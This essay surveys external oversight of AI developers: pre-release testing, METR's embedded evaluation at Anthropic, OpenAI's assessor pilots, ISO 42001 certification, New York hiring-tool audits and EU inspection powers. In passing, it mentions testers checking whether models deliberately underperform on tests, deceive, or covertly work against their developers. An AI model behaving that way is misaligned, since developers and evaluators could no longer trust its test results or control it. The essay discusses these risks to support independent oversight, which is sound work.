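OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Tests by outsiders before the release of GPT-5 included its skill at cyberattacks, its ability to help plan laboratory work and its tendency to deceive. Some groups got versions without the usual safeguards, which showed what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Others could read the model's written reasoning, which might reveal whether it was deliberately doing badly on a test.

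OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. It also checks what assessors plan to publish for accuracy and confidential information, and must approve it. The contract excerpts it has released treat the contract's terms and everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. A tester who found a serious flaw before launch would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to warn the public.

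Access before release also tends to come late in a model's development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on company procedures that a tester with only the model can't see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model.

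Google gave outside testers early access to Gemini 3, and Microsoft had clinicians help evaluate Copilot Health. Neither company's yearly report identifies a release that an outside tester's finding delayed or stopped, so readers can't tell whether the outsiders had any influence.

OpenAI was more informative about gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. It retrained a model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what criminals could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. It changed the final experiment in response, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Those records show that the reviewers improved the test, though OpenAI chose the question it addressed.

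METR has reviewed a company's whole argument about a risk. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It published one review of the original report and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what the criticism achieved.

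In a pilot that began the same month, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Unlike tests run just before a public release, a review like this can cover how companies use their models internally.

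### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, hires a certification firm and decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. The auditors read the company's procedures, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow those procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, and Microsoft has one that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot.

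The certificate confirms that the company has a working system for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting mistakes, but not that any product is safe or fair. Suppose the developer of the hiring tool allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between women and men in the rate of wrongful rejections. The team measures a gap of 9 points, files the result on time and gets the right officer's signature. The auditors would find everything in order, even though the tool wrongly rejected 900 more of every 10,000 qualified women than of every 10,000 qualified men.

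Certification is still useful for checking whether a company follows its written framework, which can't be determined by scoring the document alone. If a company promises a test and then skips it, an auditor who samples that release should notice the missing record. But customers usually see only the certificate, so they may never learn how many such gaps the auditors found.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

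In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions.

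Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them, as Boero (2026) also emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR published two reports on November 5. It had started work on August 12 and done most of it before the October announcement. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

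The larger report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate of how much AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's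 internal systems or unreleased models. The benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

The smaller report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears more directly on Anthropic's rules. It covers one section of a risk report that Anthropic published in August on the models it had by July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, so it could challenge the company on a point that other outsiders could only guess at. It published its review almost four months after July 15, too late to affect any release in between.

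### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the rest.

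| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, then the monitoring system | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the second part is only a preliminary agreement |
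| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce was not due to start until December and Apollo's pilot lasts four months, so their reports should appear in 2027. The assessors will write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI set out in September included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify if the assessors found that the company skipped a test.

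Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters most for the fifth link, the person who decides. An evaluator may well learn in conversation that a senior manager overruled a safety officer but find no document that proves it. If OpenAI refused to confirm the account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

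Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so under these terms the public would not have seen Transluce's findings about it. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

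Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who worked with outside evaluators in a safety job at OpenAI before the company fired him, said it was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

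Mowshowitz welcomes the program but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Work like Goodfire's may make OpenAI's models safer, but it's a poor way to check whether the company keeps its promises.

### Compelled audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to products like the hiring tool. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use one in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

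The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected category. For the hiring tool in the first example, the women's ratio would be 0.68. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post that figure and keep using the tool. The ratio doesn't measure how many qualified people the tool rejected, so the audit can't show whether the tool meets its developer's requirement for equal error rates.

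According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), city rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence. If an employer never recorded applicants' race or gender, the auditor may need artificial data to get a statistically meaningful result.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, which came from fewer than 5% of the employers.

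The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over that decision. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has an obvious reason to decide that recruiters make the real choices. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether its silence is lawful.

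An audit of the law's enforcement, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, suggests that some of the silence did hide violations. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by defining its scope by computing power and revenue, which leaves a company less room to exempt itself.

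### Who should choose the auditor

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argue that policymakers have neglected auditors who have no contract with the company and can act for the people its products affect. These auditors struggle to get access, risk retaliation, and can't make a company respond to what they find. After comparing audits in finance, environmental protection and health, the researchers concluded that requiring audits would not by itself produce accountability. It also matters who accredits the auditors, who gives them access and what must happen after a bad result.

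Some of the best evidence on whether auditors report honestly when the companies they audit pay them comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and emissions are easier to measure than most AI risks. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that professional pride alone will keep auditors honest.

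METR and Transluce take no fee from the company, but they still depend on it for access, and an evaluator who wants to return next year may soften a conclusion. More than 100 researchers and organization leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, proposed safeguards in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want several evaluator organizations in each company, protection from retaliation, direct access to the board, and redactions limited to specified interests and subject to a time limit. They also say evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so its role as an evaluator fits poorly with that condition.

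Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Published details can help attackers, and each additional person with access to model weights is another possible route for theft. These risks justify background checks, secure computers and some redactions, but not withholding a finding because it embarrasses the company.

Commercial secrecy is a harder case. In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The letter didn't explain why the committee could not read the evidence in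 confidence.

### Inspectors with legal powers

A regulator with the power to inspect doesn't need the company's agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and it has the right to access the source code. An inspector can therefore follow a principle through all six links if the company kept records of each.

National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk products such as the hiring tool once the postponed rules apply. The developer of a hiring tool will generally assess its own compliance, without an outside auditor, before putting the tool on sale. Afterward, an authority can demand the technical documentation and the training and testing data. It could find that the fairness test showed a 6-point gap, check what limit the developer had set, and require a fix. Because the authority must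 protect trade secrets, rejected applicants might learn only that it had ordered a change.

Regulators have much broader powers than embedded evaluators, but the EU's small evaluation unit has to cover the whole European market, while METR's team can concentrate on one company.
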